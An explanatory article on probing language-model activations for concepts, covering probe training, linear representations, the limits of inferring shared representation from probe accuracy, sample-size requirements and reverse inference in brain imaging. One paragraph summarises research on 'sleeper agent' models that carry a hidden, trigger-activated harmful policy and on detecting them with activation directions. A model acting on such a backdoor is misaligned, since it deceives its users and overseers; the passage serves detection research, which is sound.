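# Probing Neural Network Activations for Concepts, and Inferring Shared Representation from Probe Accuracy

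## What a probe measures and what is inferred from it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to predict whether a named concept is present in the network's input. Training the probe does not change the network. The concept can be grammatical (this word is a verb), semantic (this review is positive) or closer to psychology (this statement is a lie). Probes take little compute to train, and since about 2015 they have become a standard tool for studying what neural networks compute.

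Researchers often use a probe's predictions to draw conclusions about the network itself. When a probe fails to distinguish two concepts, or when a probe for one concept also responds to the other, they may conclude that the network represents both in the same way. When a probe responds to a new input, they may conclude that the network is in the state named by the probe's label. Whether either conclusion follows depends on what a probe measures.

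### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts: an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, as

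$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

A probe usually reads the activation vector $h_\ell$ at one token. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, so information from an early layer can remain there after the last layer that uses it. A probe detects this leftover information as readily as information that the output depends on.

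### Building and scoring a probe

To probe for the concept "this statement is false", researchers might collect several hundred statements and label each one true or false. The labels determine which concept the probe can learn to detect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that probing can only find concepts that somebody has already defined precisely enough to build good data for.

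Next the researchers run the network on each statement and record the activation at one layer and one token, often the last token, because by then the network has processed the whole text. Nobody knows in advance which layer will work best, so researchers commonly train a probe at every layer, often at every token position too, and keep the best one. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes this kind of sweep. The best of several hundred probes will look good partly by luck, so its final score should come from texts that weren't used to choose it.

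Then comes the fitting. Logistic regression, the usual method, turns an activation $h$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{false}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. With $y_i=1$ for a false training statement, $y_i=0$ for a true one, and $p_i$ for the predicted probability, fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise

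$$-\sum_i\bigl[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

The probe classifies a statement as false when $w\cdot h+b$ is above zero. This score depends only on the position of the activation $h$ along the direction $w$.

A cruder method subtracts the average activation of the true statements from the average activation of the false ones:

$$u=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}h_i-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0}h_i .$$

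The score of a new statement is then $u\cdot h$. This difference of class means doesn't account for correlations between the numbers in $h$. Logistic regression uses those correlations, so it can separate classes whose means are close together, but it is more likely to overfit the training set.

The last step is to score the probe on held-out texts. Accuracy is the share it classifies correctly, and with two equally common classes guessing gives 50%. If nine statements in ten are true, a rule that always outputs "true" reaches 90% without using the activations, and a probe has to beat that. AUROC avoids this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the mix of classes. It also doesn't depend on the threshold. If a probe gives every false statement a score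 between 3 and 4 and every true one a score between 1 and 2, but its threshold is 0, its accuracy on balanced data is 50% and its AUROC is 1. This can easily happen when researchers apply a probe to a new kind of text, and accuracy alone would make the probe look useless there.

What a probe's test score shows also depends on how much the test data differ from the training data. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained a probe to detect whether an earlier value in a multi-step problem had been corrupted. Holding out whole problems, so that no variant of a test problem appeared in training, changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. A harder test excluded one type of error from training, and the AUROC on the excluded type still stayed above 0.91 for every model and error type. This result is better evidence that the probe detects something general than a high score on a random split would be.

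High probe scores can be surprisingly easy to get. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models with a hidden policy that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The researchers computed a direction as the difference between mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the direction picked out triggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to triggered and untriggered inputs lying so far apart that many directions separate them. The direction is an excellent detector, but its success is poor evidence that it represents danger specifically.

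### The linear representation hypothesis

Logistic regression and the difference of means both look for a direction in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is that each concept corresponds to a direction, that an activation's extent along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding the direction to the activations pushes the output towards the concept. Early support came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman".

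The strong version of the hypothesis is that networks represent every concept they use this way, and the weak version is that they represent only some concepts this way. The strong version is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including language models that represent the days of the week in a circle and recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric shells. These counterexamples don't refute the weak version, but it is little help in determining whether a particular model represents a particular concept this way. Evidence that one model has a direction for sentiment does not establish that another model has one, or that the first model has one for deceit.

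A probe can score poorly because of how its concept is labelled, even when the activations contain the information. The same survey describes an example from Nanda and colleagues (2023), who trained linear probes on a network that had learned from game records of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were 62 to 75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the same squares as "mine" or "yours", from the standpoint of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer. Because the players take turns, "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so a fixed direction for colour cannot match "mine" on every move. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only for a stated model, location, definition of the concept and dataset.

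### Early history

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two studies from 2015. One of them, *What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015), trained linear classifiers on word embeddings in seven languages. These embeddings give each word a single fixed vector. With one common type of embedding, the classifier got the part of speech right about 94% of the time. Köhn compared such scores with a baseline and an approximate upper limit. The baseline is the accuracy of always choosing the most common class, which needs no information about the word. The upper limit is the accuracy of giving each word its most probable class, since its vector doesn't change with context.

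The name "probe" came a year later, in Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a classifier of the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, the many-class version of logistic regression, at each layer of image-recognition networks, and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

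Yet no layer can add information about the image. If $X$ is the image, $Y$ an early layer and $Z$ a later layer computed from it, then $I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$ by a theorem of information theory, where $I$ is the information that one variable carries about another. The later layers only put existing information about the picture into a form that a linear classifier could use. So a probe score measures how accessible information is to one kind of classifier, not how much information is there. Alain and Bengio also probed a small digit-recognition network before any training. Its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a concept can become easier to decode even in a network that has learned nothing.

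In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to separate images of a concept, such as striped things, from random images. They used the vector perpendicular to the boundary to represent the concept and called it a concept activation vector. Any set of images yields such a vector, even a random set, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times against different random images, and kept only concepts with consistent results. They also noticed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors pointing in similar directions. To separate such concepts, they trained a classifier on one directly against the other. They did not treat the similarity, which is to be expected for related concepts, as a sign that the network failed to tell brown hair from black.

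### Three tests

Their two kinds of vector correspond to two kinds of experiment. In a detection test, a probe separates examples of concept A from neutral examples. In a discrimination test, it separates examples of A from examples of concept B. A third kind, the transfer test, scores a probe on a different concept or setting from the one it was trained on, as with the unseen error types above.

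Detection tests are by far the easiest to pass, because A may differ from neutral text in many ways and a probe can use any one of them. Two probes can therefore both pass without relying on the same difference. Transfer and discrimination tests provide evidence about whether they do, so arguments about shared representation depend on those tests.

### Three claims

The weakest claim that a probe can support is that a concept is decodable, meaning that some probe of a stated kind predicts it from the activations better than a suitable baseline. Even this claim is relative because, as Belinkov explains, a probing score depends on the probe, the labelled data, the network and the data used to train the network. Scores for different concepts are also not on a common scale. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech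 sound with 70.3%, but this does not show that the speaker's identity shapes the activations more.

A failure to decode a property supports even weaker conclusions. Low accuracy does not establish that the property is absent from the network, though some early probing papers read it that way. One of the principles in *Before the Choice* (2026) is that a failed detection is evidence only about what the tested instrument can find in the tested population, and the Othello result illustrates this.

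A stronger claim is that the network represents the concept, but people disagree about what "represents" means. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that much probing work rests on the strong assumption that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing to a similar, respected view in philosophy, that representing something means carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire.

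*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) attributes three criteria for representation to the philosopher Harding: the activations carry information about the concept, the system uses that information, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the concept. Smoke carries information about fire but fails the third criterion because it cannot misrepresent fire. The use criterion also depends on the task, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) emphasises, so a network might represent a character's fear when it continues a story but not when it counts the words.

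Whether two concepts share a representation depends heavily on how representation is defined. If a signal represents a concept simply by carrying information about it, two concepts share a representation whenever one signal varies with both, which is common. Under Harding's definition, the network must also use that signal for both concepts, which a probe score cannot establish.

The strongest claim, that the network uses the concept, needs an experiment that changes the activations and observes the output. Researchers either add a concept's direction (steering) or remove the information that a probe could use (erasure). Such an experiment can show that a network uses information even when the probes tried have failed to detect it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf of function vectors, which are activation vectors that represent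 a task a model has learned from examples in its prompt. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vectors steered the output even though three decoding methods, including a two-layer probe, had all failed to read the answer.

### An invented example: fear and anger

In a hypothetical experiment, a research team collects equal numbers of passages that express fear, passages that express anger, and neutral passages. They record a language model's activations at one middle layer and train linear probes on them.

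| Test | Trained on | Scored on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | fear against neutral | fear against neutral | 95% |
| Detection | anger against neutral | anger against neutral | 95% |
| Transfer | fear against neutral | anger against neutral | 94% |
| Transfer | anger against neutral | fear against neutral | 94% |
| Discrimination | fear against anger | fear against anger | 52% |

The shared-representation inference is the step from successful transfer or failed discrimination to the conclusion that a model uses one representation or mechanism. Here, the conclusion would be that the model has a single representation for both emotions. This may be right, since the model may compute one quantity, something like "a person is upset", and keep nothing at this layer that marks which emotion it is.

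The same table could also come from a model with two representations that this probe cannot separate. If the activations for fear formed a ring and those for anger sat inside it, the two groups would have the same average, and logistic regression would score near chance. A probe that measured distance from the centre would tell them apart. The difference could also lie at another layer or token.

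Or the team may have too little data. With 200 held-out passages, a measured accuracy of 52% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 45% to 59%. The training set may also be too small. A few hundred passages may be plenty for learning to separate emotional from neutral text, but fear and anger differ less, so separating them may take thousands. A linear probe has several thousand weights, so on a small training set it can separate fear from anger perfectly using chance differences in wording and then fail on new passages.

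The remaining possible explanation is a confound, a property that varies with the concept in the data and that the probe may detect instead. For example, the fear and anger passages may be first-person outbursts with exclamation marks, while the neutral ones come from an encyclopedia. Both detection probes could then be detecting style, and each would transfer to the other emotion because the style is the same. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work on highly accurate probes that exploited the format of a task. For a related problem, *Excess Separability* (2026) requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. A confound would explain the transfer but not the 52%, so it would have to combine with one of the other explanations.

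A probe accuracy of 52% would be odd in a real language model, because frightened and angry people use different words, and activations usually retain a good deal of information about the words. The team should check whether the labels were accidentally shuffled before reporting a shared representation.

If the team then runs the fear probe on the model's own replies, gets a high score and reports that the model is afraid, they have made a reverse inference. A reverse inference goes from an observed activation pattern to the claim that a particular state is present. It is reliable only to the extent that the pattern is rare when the state is absent.

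## What follows logically when a probe separates two concepts, and when it does not

In the hypothetical fear-and-anger experiment, a discrimination score of 52% was compatible with several very different models, while a score of 95% would have been compatible with fewer. This asymmetry applies to every probe, however well researchers train it, because a probe is a function of the activations. If its outputs differ, the activations must differ, but matching outputs don't show that the activations match.

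### Different outputs and equal outputs

Write $h(s)$ for the activation that a network computes, at a fixed layer and token, when it processes the text $s$, and write $f$ for a trained probe. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves the following for any two texts:

$$f(h(s_1))\neq f(h(s_2))\ \Rightarrow\ h(s_1)\neq h(s_2).$$

If a probe $f$ gives different outputs for two activations, the activations must differ, because $f$ always returns the same output for the same input.

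Equal probe outputs do not imply equal activations. For example, a probe that uses only the first coordinate gives the same output for $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are different activations. Equal outputs imply equal activations only if the probe loses no information, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different activations that the network can produce.

Ordinary probes discard nearly all the information in an activation. A linear probe might turn 4,096 numbers into one score, and moving the activation along any of the 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to the probe's weight vector $w$ leaves that score unchanged. Converting the score to a yes or no discards more. Mahran therefore treats a probe as giving only a lower bound on the distinctions in a representation. A better probe can raise this bound, but an additional probe raises it only if it separates a pair of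 inputs that none of the existing probes separates.

A discrimination test compares two sets of texts, and the same asymmetry holds there. Suppose concepts A and B are equally common, and let $R$ be the set of activations that the probe labels A. Its true accuracy is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bigl[P_A(R)-P_B(R)\bigr],$$

where $P_A(R)$ is the share of A texts whose activations fall in $R$. If this is above 50%, the two concepts have different distributions of activations. If it is exactly 50%, A and B activations fall in $R$ equally often, which is a fact about one region. The distributions are identical only if the same holds for every region, or in other words if every possible probe scores 50%.

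When a probe separates two concepts, their activations differ, but the difference need not be the one in the labels. Suppose one coordinate tracks how upset a character is, whatever the emotion, and another tracks whether the passage mentions weapons. A probe could separate anger from fear using only the weapons coordinate, even though the network represents both emotions with the same coordinate. High accuracy therefore rules out that the two sets of activations are the same, but not that they share a component.

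### Four points that no straight line can sort

A linear probe can fail to separate two concepts even when their activations clearly differ, as an example with four activations in two dimensions shows. Concept A lies at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and concept B lies at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both concepts have a mean activation of $(0,0)$.

Take $y=1$ for A. The slope of the logistic regression loss with respect to the weights is $\sum_i(p_i-y_i)h_i$. With all weights and the constant at zero, every $p_i$ is ½, and the slope becomes

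$$-\tfrac12\bigl[(1,1)+(-1,-1)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[(1,-1)+(-1,1)\bigr]=(0,0).$$

The slope with respect to the constant is also zero. The loss is convex and the points don't lie on one line, so this is its only minimum. Logistic regression learns $w=(0,0)$ and $b=0$, gives all four points a probability of ½, and labels them all B, so its accuracy is 50%. The difference of class means is also the zero vector.

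| Activation | Concept | Logistic score | $x_1+x_2-1$ | $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $(-1,-1)$ | A | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| $(1,-1)$ | B | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| $(-1,1)$ | B | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The sign of the product $x_1x_2$ sorts the points perfectly. A straight cut can get 75%. For example, the rule "A if $x_1+x_2>1$" misclassifies only $(-1,-1)$. Logistic regression doesn't find this rule because it minimises the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. With the scores in the table, the rule's total loss is 3.99, against 2.77 for zero weights. No straight cut can do better than 75%, because it would have to get all four points right. To get both A points right, $w\cdot h+b$ must be positive at two opposite points, so $b$ must be positive. By the same argument, getting both B points right requires $b$ to be negative.

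So "logistic regression scored 50%" is a weaker finding than "no linear probe beats 50%". The calculation generalises to any number of dimensions, where zero weights minimise the expected log loss exactly when the two classes have the same average activation. A chance score from logistic regression, even with unlimited data, is therefore mainly evidence about the classes' average activations.

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested this case in 64 dimensions, using a random linear map and shift to hide the two coordinates. A linear probe reached 50.1% balanced accuracy, and a quadratic probe, which can use products of coordinates, reached 100%. They also built patterns on a circle that need a polynomial of degree $N$. For every $N$ from 2 to 8, probes of degree $N-1$ stayed at chance, while probes of degree $N$ scored 98.5 to 99.5%.

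Subject-verb agreement has the same structure as the four points, because it depends on whether two grammatical numbers are equal. Lee and Kondor tested this on Pythia, a family of small open language models. They trained linear probes on the subject and the verb, then combined the probe scores. For the largest model they tried, a linear combination detected agreement with an AUROC of 0.755, and adding a single product of two linear scores raised this to 0.955. A probe with all the products reached only 0.872 because it overfitted. Training on limited data may not find the better probes that a larger family contains.

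A network can often separate the four points itself. An MLP with two ReLU units can compute $\max(0,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,-x_1-x_2)$, which is 2 for both A points and 0 for both B points, so a linear probe after that layer would score 100%. The concepts are the same before and after the layer, so a linear probe's failure at one layer is weak evidence about what the next layer can do with the same activations.

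### Information in the text and information a probe can use

A natural response is to try ever more powerful probes until one succeeds or all of them fail. The trouble is that, with no restriction on the probe, the answer is known before the experiment begins. The theorem that stops later layers from adding information about an image, called the data-processing inequality, applies equally to a text and its activations. If $T$ is the label, $S$ the text and $R$ the activations, then

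$$I(T;R)\le I(T;S).$$

A perfect reader could find in the text any information that an unrestricted probe can find in the activations. If the passages labelled "fear" and "anger" don't differ in any way related to their labels, every probe will fail because of the dataset.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) assumes that no two word positions, in any sentences, receive the same activation vector. The text is then also a function of the activations, so the inequality holds in both directions and $I(T;R)=I(T;S)$, which means the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does. The paper concludes that we learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

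For current language models, their assumption is close to a theorem. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. The proof covers transformers in which each token can use only earlier text, with smooth components, random starting weights and any finite number of training steps. The squared distance between two prompts' activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case, and the paper also shows that training doesn't move the weights into that set. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same activation. Rounding the numbers to low precision or giving two tokens the same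 starting vector can break the guarantee.

If a person can tell the fear passages from the anger passages, then some function of the last-token activation can too. So even if a probe fails to separate them, it is almost certainly false that the model has no information about which emotion a passage expresses. But that function may be very hard to find, and the difference it uses may be tiny. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether an answer exists from how hard it is to find. When reconstructing a prompt from its activations, exactly one answer is correct, but it is difficult to compute efficiently.

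Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show how far a probe's score can fall below the information present. They compared BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector dependent on its sentence, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. A BERT vector identifies the word, so it must contain at least as much information about part of speech as the fastText vector. In Turkish, however, the best of 50 probes trained on BERT vectors left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech, while the best of 50 trained on fastText vectors left only 0.23. The researchers attribute this discrepancy to the difficulty of learning the required functions from a finite training set, and they call for a definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

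Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. Choose a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ be the lowest average log loss that a member of the family can achieve when predicting $Y$ from $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ the lowest it can achieve without $X$. The usable information is the improvement:

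$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

For the four points, the usable information about the concept is 0 bits if $\mathcal V$ contains only logistic regressions and 1 bit, the maximum, if it also contains quadratic probes. Each value is correct for its set of probes, so a claim that a concept is decodable has to state the kind of probe.

Usable information, unlike ordinary information, can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything in the original but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, as the two-unit MLP above does when it transforms the four points.

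The choice of probe family affects results in practice. Lee and colleagues describe a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Comparisons between representations also depend on which maps are allowed between them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that two representations can look different under rigid maps and identical under more flexible ones.

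For a claim about how a network treats two concepts, the most relevant family of probes is the set of functions that the network's later layers can compute from the activations. Nobody knows how to describe that family exactly. Linear probes are clearly too narrow, since one small MLP can classify the four points correctly, and unrestricted probes are far too broad. Lee and Kondor offer a principled order for trying the alternatives. They require the family of scores to be a finite-dimensional linear space and to stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates plus a shift. Apart from the trivial family, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both conditions, so quadratic probes come next after linear ones. A full quadratic probe on 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million coefficients, though, so researchers must restrict it, for instance to a few products of linear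 scores.

### When two models share the concepts that probes detect

Lee and Kondor also prove that two models, as opposed to two concepts, share a representation under certain conditions. The models must give identical output scores for every input, and each must compute those scores by multiplying its final activation, a vector of length $d$, by a matrix of rank $d$. The final activations of at least one model must also span all $d$ dimensions. Then a unique invertible linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's. If the output step includes added constants, the map may include a shift. So any linear probe on one model's final activations has an exact counterpart on the other's.

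Lee and Kondor's other theorem does not require the two models to agree on every output, which real models rarely do. It assumes that each model has a bank of linear probes, that the two banks can compute the same set of functions of the input, and that neither bank contains redundant probes. Within each model, some directions have no effect on any probe in the bank. Once these directions are removed, the remaining spaces of the two models correspond exactly.

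Choosing $k$ independent functions from the common set gives each input a list of $k$ scores. The list is the same for both models, and in each model it determines the visible part of the activation. The shared space is the space of these lists. The theorem doesn't constrain the directions that the probes miss, or how either model arrived at the scores.

Assuming identical functions is much stronger than assuming high accuracy. Two probes that each classify 95% of the same texts correctly can disagree on 10% of them. Lee and Kondor prove approximate versions of the result, in which the error grows when the two sets of functions differ or when a bank of probes contains near-duplicates. The exact map between activations applies only to the last layer, and Lee and Kondor say middle layers may follow different rules.

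Their experiments show partial sharing. They trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B and transferred them to Mistral-7B, a model from another developer, using unlabelled texts to align the two. The transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment and 0.93 for toxicity, but only 0.67 for attempts to bypass safety training. On a network with random weights, the five transferred probes they report scored 0.51 to 0.63.

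The researchers also left privacy violations out of a bank of eight concepts, and only 1.4% of the privacy probe's direction lay in the space that the bank covered. The concept still transferred to Mistral through that space with an AUROC of 0.68. Lee and Kondor attribute transfers of this kind to correlations between the concepts in the data. Transfer can therefore be above chance even when the directions of two concepts barely overlap.

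Almudévar and Ortega also warn that two representations can contain the same information about a coarse label but different information about a more detailed one. For example, two representations might be interchangeable for telling emotional from neutral text while only one of them distinguishes fear from anger. If they contain the same information about the detailed label, however, they also contain the same information about any simpler label derived from it.

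### How much data a null result needs

Suppose a suitable family of probes has been chosen and the probe labels 100 of 200 balanced test passages correctly. The standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/200}$, or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 43% to 57%. To narrow it to plus or minus 2 points takes

$$n=0.25\left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 2{,}400$$

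test passages. These must be independent. If the 200 passages are really 20 stories in ten wordings each, the amount of evidence may be closer to 20 passages than to 200.

A non-significant result against 50% accuracy supports the claim that the model doesn't distinguish the concepts only if the test had enough power. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. With 200 passages and a probe whose true accuracy is 55%, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level has a power of about 29%. The test would need about 780 passages to reach 80% power.

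Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that a probe's accuracy differs meaningfully from chance, and requires evidence to reject it. Researchers decide in advance which differences from chance are too small to matter, say less than 5 percentage points. They then test two hypotheses, that the true accuracy is at least 55% and that it is at most 45%, and claim equivalence only if they reject both. The lower limit matters because a probe that is reliably wrong also separates the concepts. With each test at the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

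With 200 passages that interval extends 5.8 points each way, so the researchers couldn't claim equivalence even if they measured exactly 50%. If the true accuracy is 50%, they need about 860 passages for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, or about 5,400 with a margin of 2 points. Datasets of these sizes are common in machine learning, so researchers who want to report a null result have little excuse for stopping at 200.

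More test passages only pin down the accuracy of the probe that the researchers happened to train. A better probe in the same family may exist. Xu and colleagues bound the error from estimating usable information on $N$ samples. If all log-probabilities lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the error is at most

$$4\mathfrak R_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

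where $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. Richer families have a larger $\mathfrak R_N$. In practice the researchers can retrain the probe on a quarter, a half and all of the training data. If its test accuracy is still rising at the end, a low score is mostly a sign that they should collect more.

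### Probe results on the causal ladder

Even a very precise probe score measures only a correlation between activations and labels. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about a network's internals using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung, association, covers whether two things vary together. The next, intervention, covers what happens when someone changes one of them. The top rung, counterfactual, covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself justify a claim on a higher one.

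In their example, if a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing the activations leads to more refusals, then the replacement changes refusal under the tested conditions. Claiming that a given change would have turned a particular harmful answer into a refusal requires counterfactual evidence, the top rung of the causal ladder.

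Joshi and colleagues don't accept a probe as sufficient evidence that "the model represents refusal here". They are right if a model must use information in order to represent it, as Harding's criteria require. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They scored the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which they acknowledge some authors may use by convention without intending a causal claim.

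Discrimination and transfer tests both show only correlations. The claim that a network uses one mechanism for fear and anger is causal, because it predicts that changing the mechanism would alter how the network handles both. Testing that prediction requires steering or erasure, and even then a direction that affects both emotions may be a mixture of two separate directions, one for each emotion.

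The ladder also limits what we can conclude when two probes find different directions. Joshi and colleagues note that a concept may occupy several dimensions, so probes trained on different datasets can find different directions in the same subspace. Perpendicular weights in a fear probe and an anger probe therefore do not prove that the concepts have separate representations. More generally, evidence can only narrow the possible explanations to a class that the available tests cannot tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

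### When chance accuracy supports a shared representation

A null result supports a shared representation more strongly the less likely it would be if the representations were separate. Suppose separate representations would give the probe a true accuracy of 55%. With 200 test passages, the probability of a non-significant result is 95% if the activations are the same and 71% if the representations are separate. The ratio is 1.3, so the result provides almost no evidence. With 2,400 passages, the probability for separate representations falls to about 0.2%, and the ratio rises to roughly 600.

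That figure assumes that the probe could have detected the difference. If there is a 20% chance that separate representations would look like the four points, where logistic regression fails however much data it has, the ratio cannot exceed about 5. Collecting more passages won't raise this limit, but trying other kinds of probe may.

Chance accuracy would be reasonably good evidence that two concepts share a representation at a given layer and token if the study met these conditions:

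- The same activations support detection of each concept against neutral text. Otherwise discrimination may fail because neither concept is decodable there at all.
- People, or a classifier that uses only the text, can tell the two sets of passages apart. If they can't, the labels may be wrong or the passages may not express different concepts.
- Quadratic probes and small neural networks fail as well as logistic regression, and more training data doesn't help them.
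- The same procedure, with the same amount of data, succeeds on another pair of concepts that are about as similar. This is the most direct check that the method could have found a difference.
- An equivalence test, with a margin chosen in advance, excludes accuracies that would matter.

Meeting all five would justify claiming that the activations for the two concepts have no difference these probes can use at that location. To extend the claim to the whole network, the researchers would have to repeat the tests at other layers and tokens, since the difference may be present elsewhere in the residual stream. To claim a shared mechanism, they would also have to change the activations and find that the network's handling of both concepts changes in the same way.

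## Reverse inference and shared patterns in brain imaging

Neuroscientists debated both inferences well before anyone trained a probe on a language model. Most of the debate concerned functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates local brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels and records one number per voxel at each time step. In a typical experiment, people perform a task and a control task, and researchers look for regions where activity differs between the two.

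Such experiments establish what a mental process does to the brain. Inferring a mental process from brain activity is harder to justify, because different processes can activate the same region. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on a related imaging method, gives the example of the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate it, but so do learning, surprise and attention. An active amygdala therefore doesn't establish that a person is afraid.

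### Broca's area and language

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) complained of an "epidemic" of such reverse inferences. For example, one team scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, during pup suckling than during cocaine administration, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

As a deduction, the argument is invalid. "If language is engaged, this region is active" and "this region is active" don't imply that language is engaged, unless nothing else activates the region. Poldrack still thought that activation could provide evidence, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate how much. If $C$ means that a process is engaged and $A$ that a region is active, then

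$$P(C\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(A\mid C)\,P(C)+P(A\mid \text{not }C)\,P(\text{not }C)}.$$

$P(C)$ is the prior probability that the process is engaged, before anyone looks at the scan. To estimate the other quantities, Poldrack searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He counted how often comparisons showed activation in a 20 mm-wide cube in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with language.

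| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. With a prior of 50%, the probability of language given activation is

$$\frac{0.191\times0.5}{0.191\times0.5+0.085\times0.5}\approx0.69.$$

The ratio of 19.1% to 8.5% is the Bayes factor, about 2.3. Whatever the prior odds that language is engaged, activation multiplies them by this number. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

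The same activation leads to very different conclusions under different priors:

| Prior probability of language | Probability after seeing activation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| 27% | 45% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 90% | 95% |

In the 27% row, the prior is the share of comparisons in the database that were about language. Fewer than half of the comparisons that activated this well-known language region were about language. Poldrack points out that researchers usually use reverse inference when the task didn't directly manipulate the process, so the prior tends to be low in those cases.

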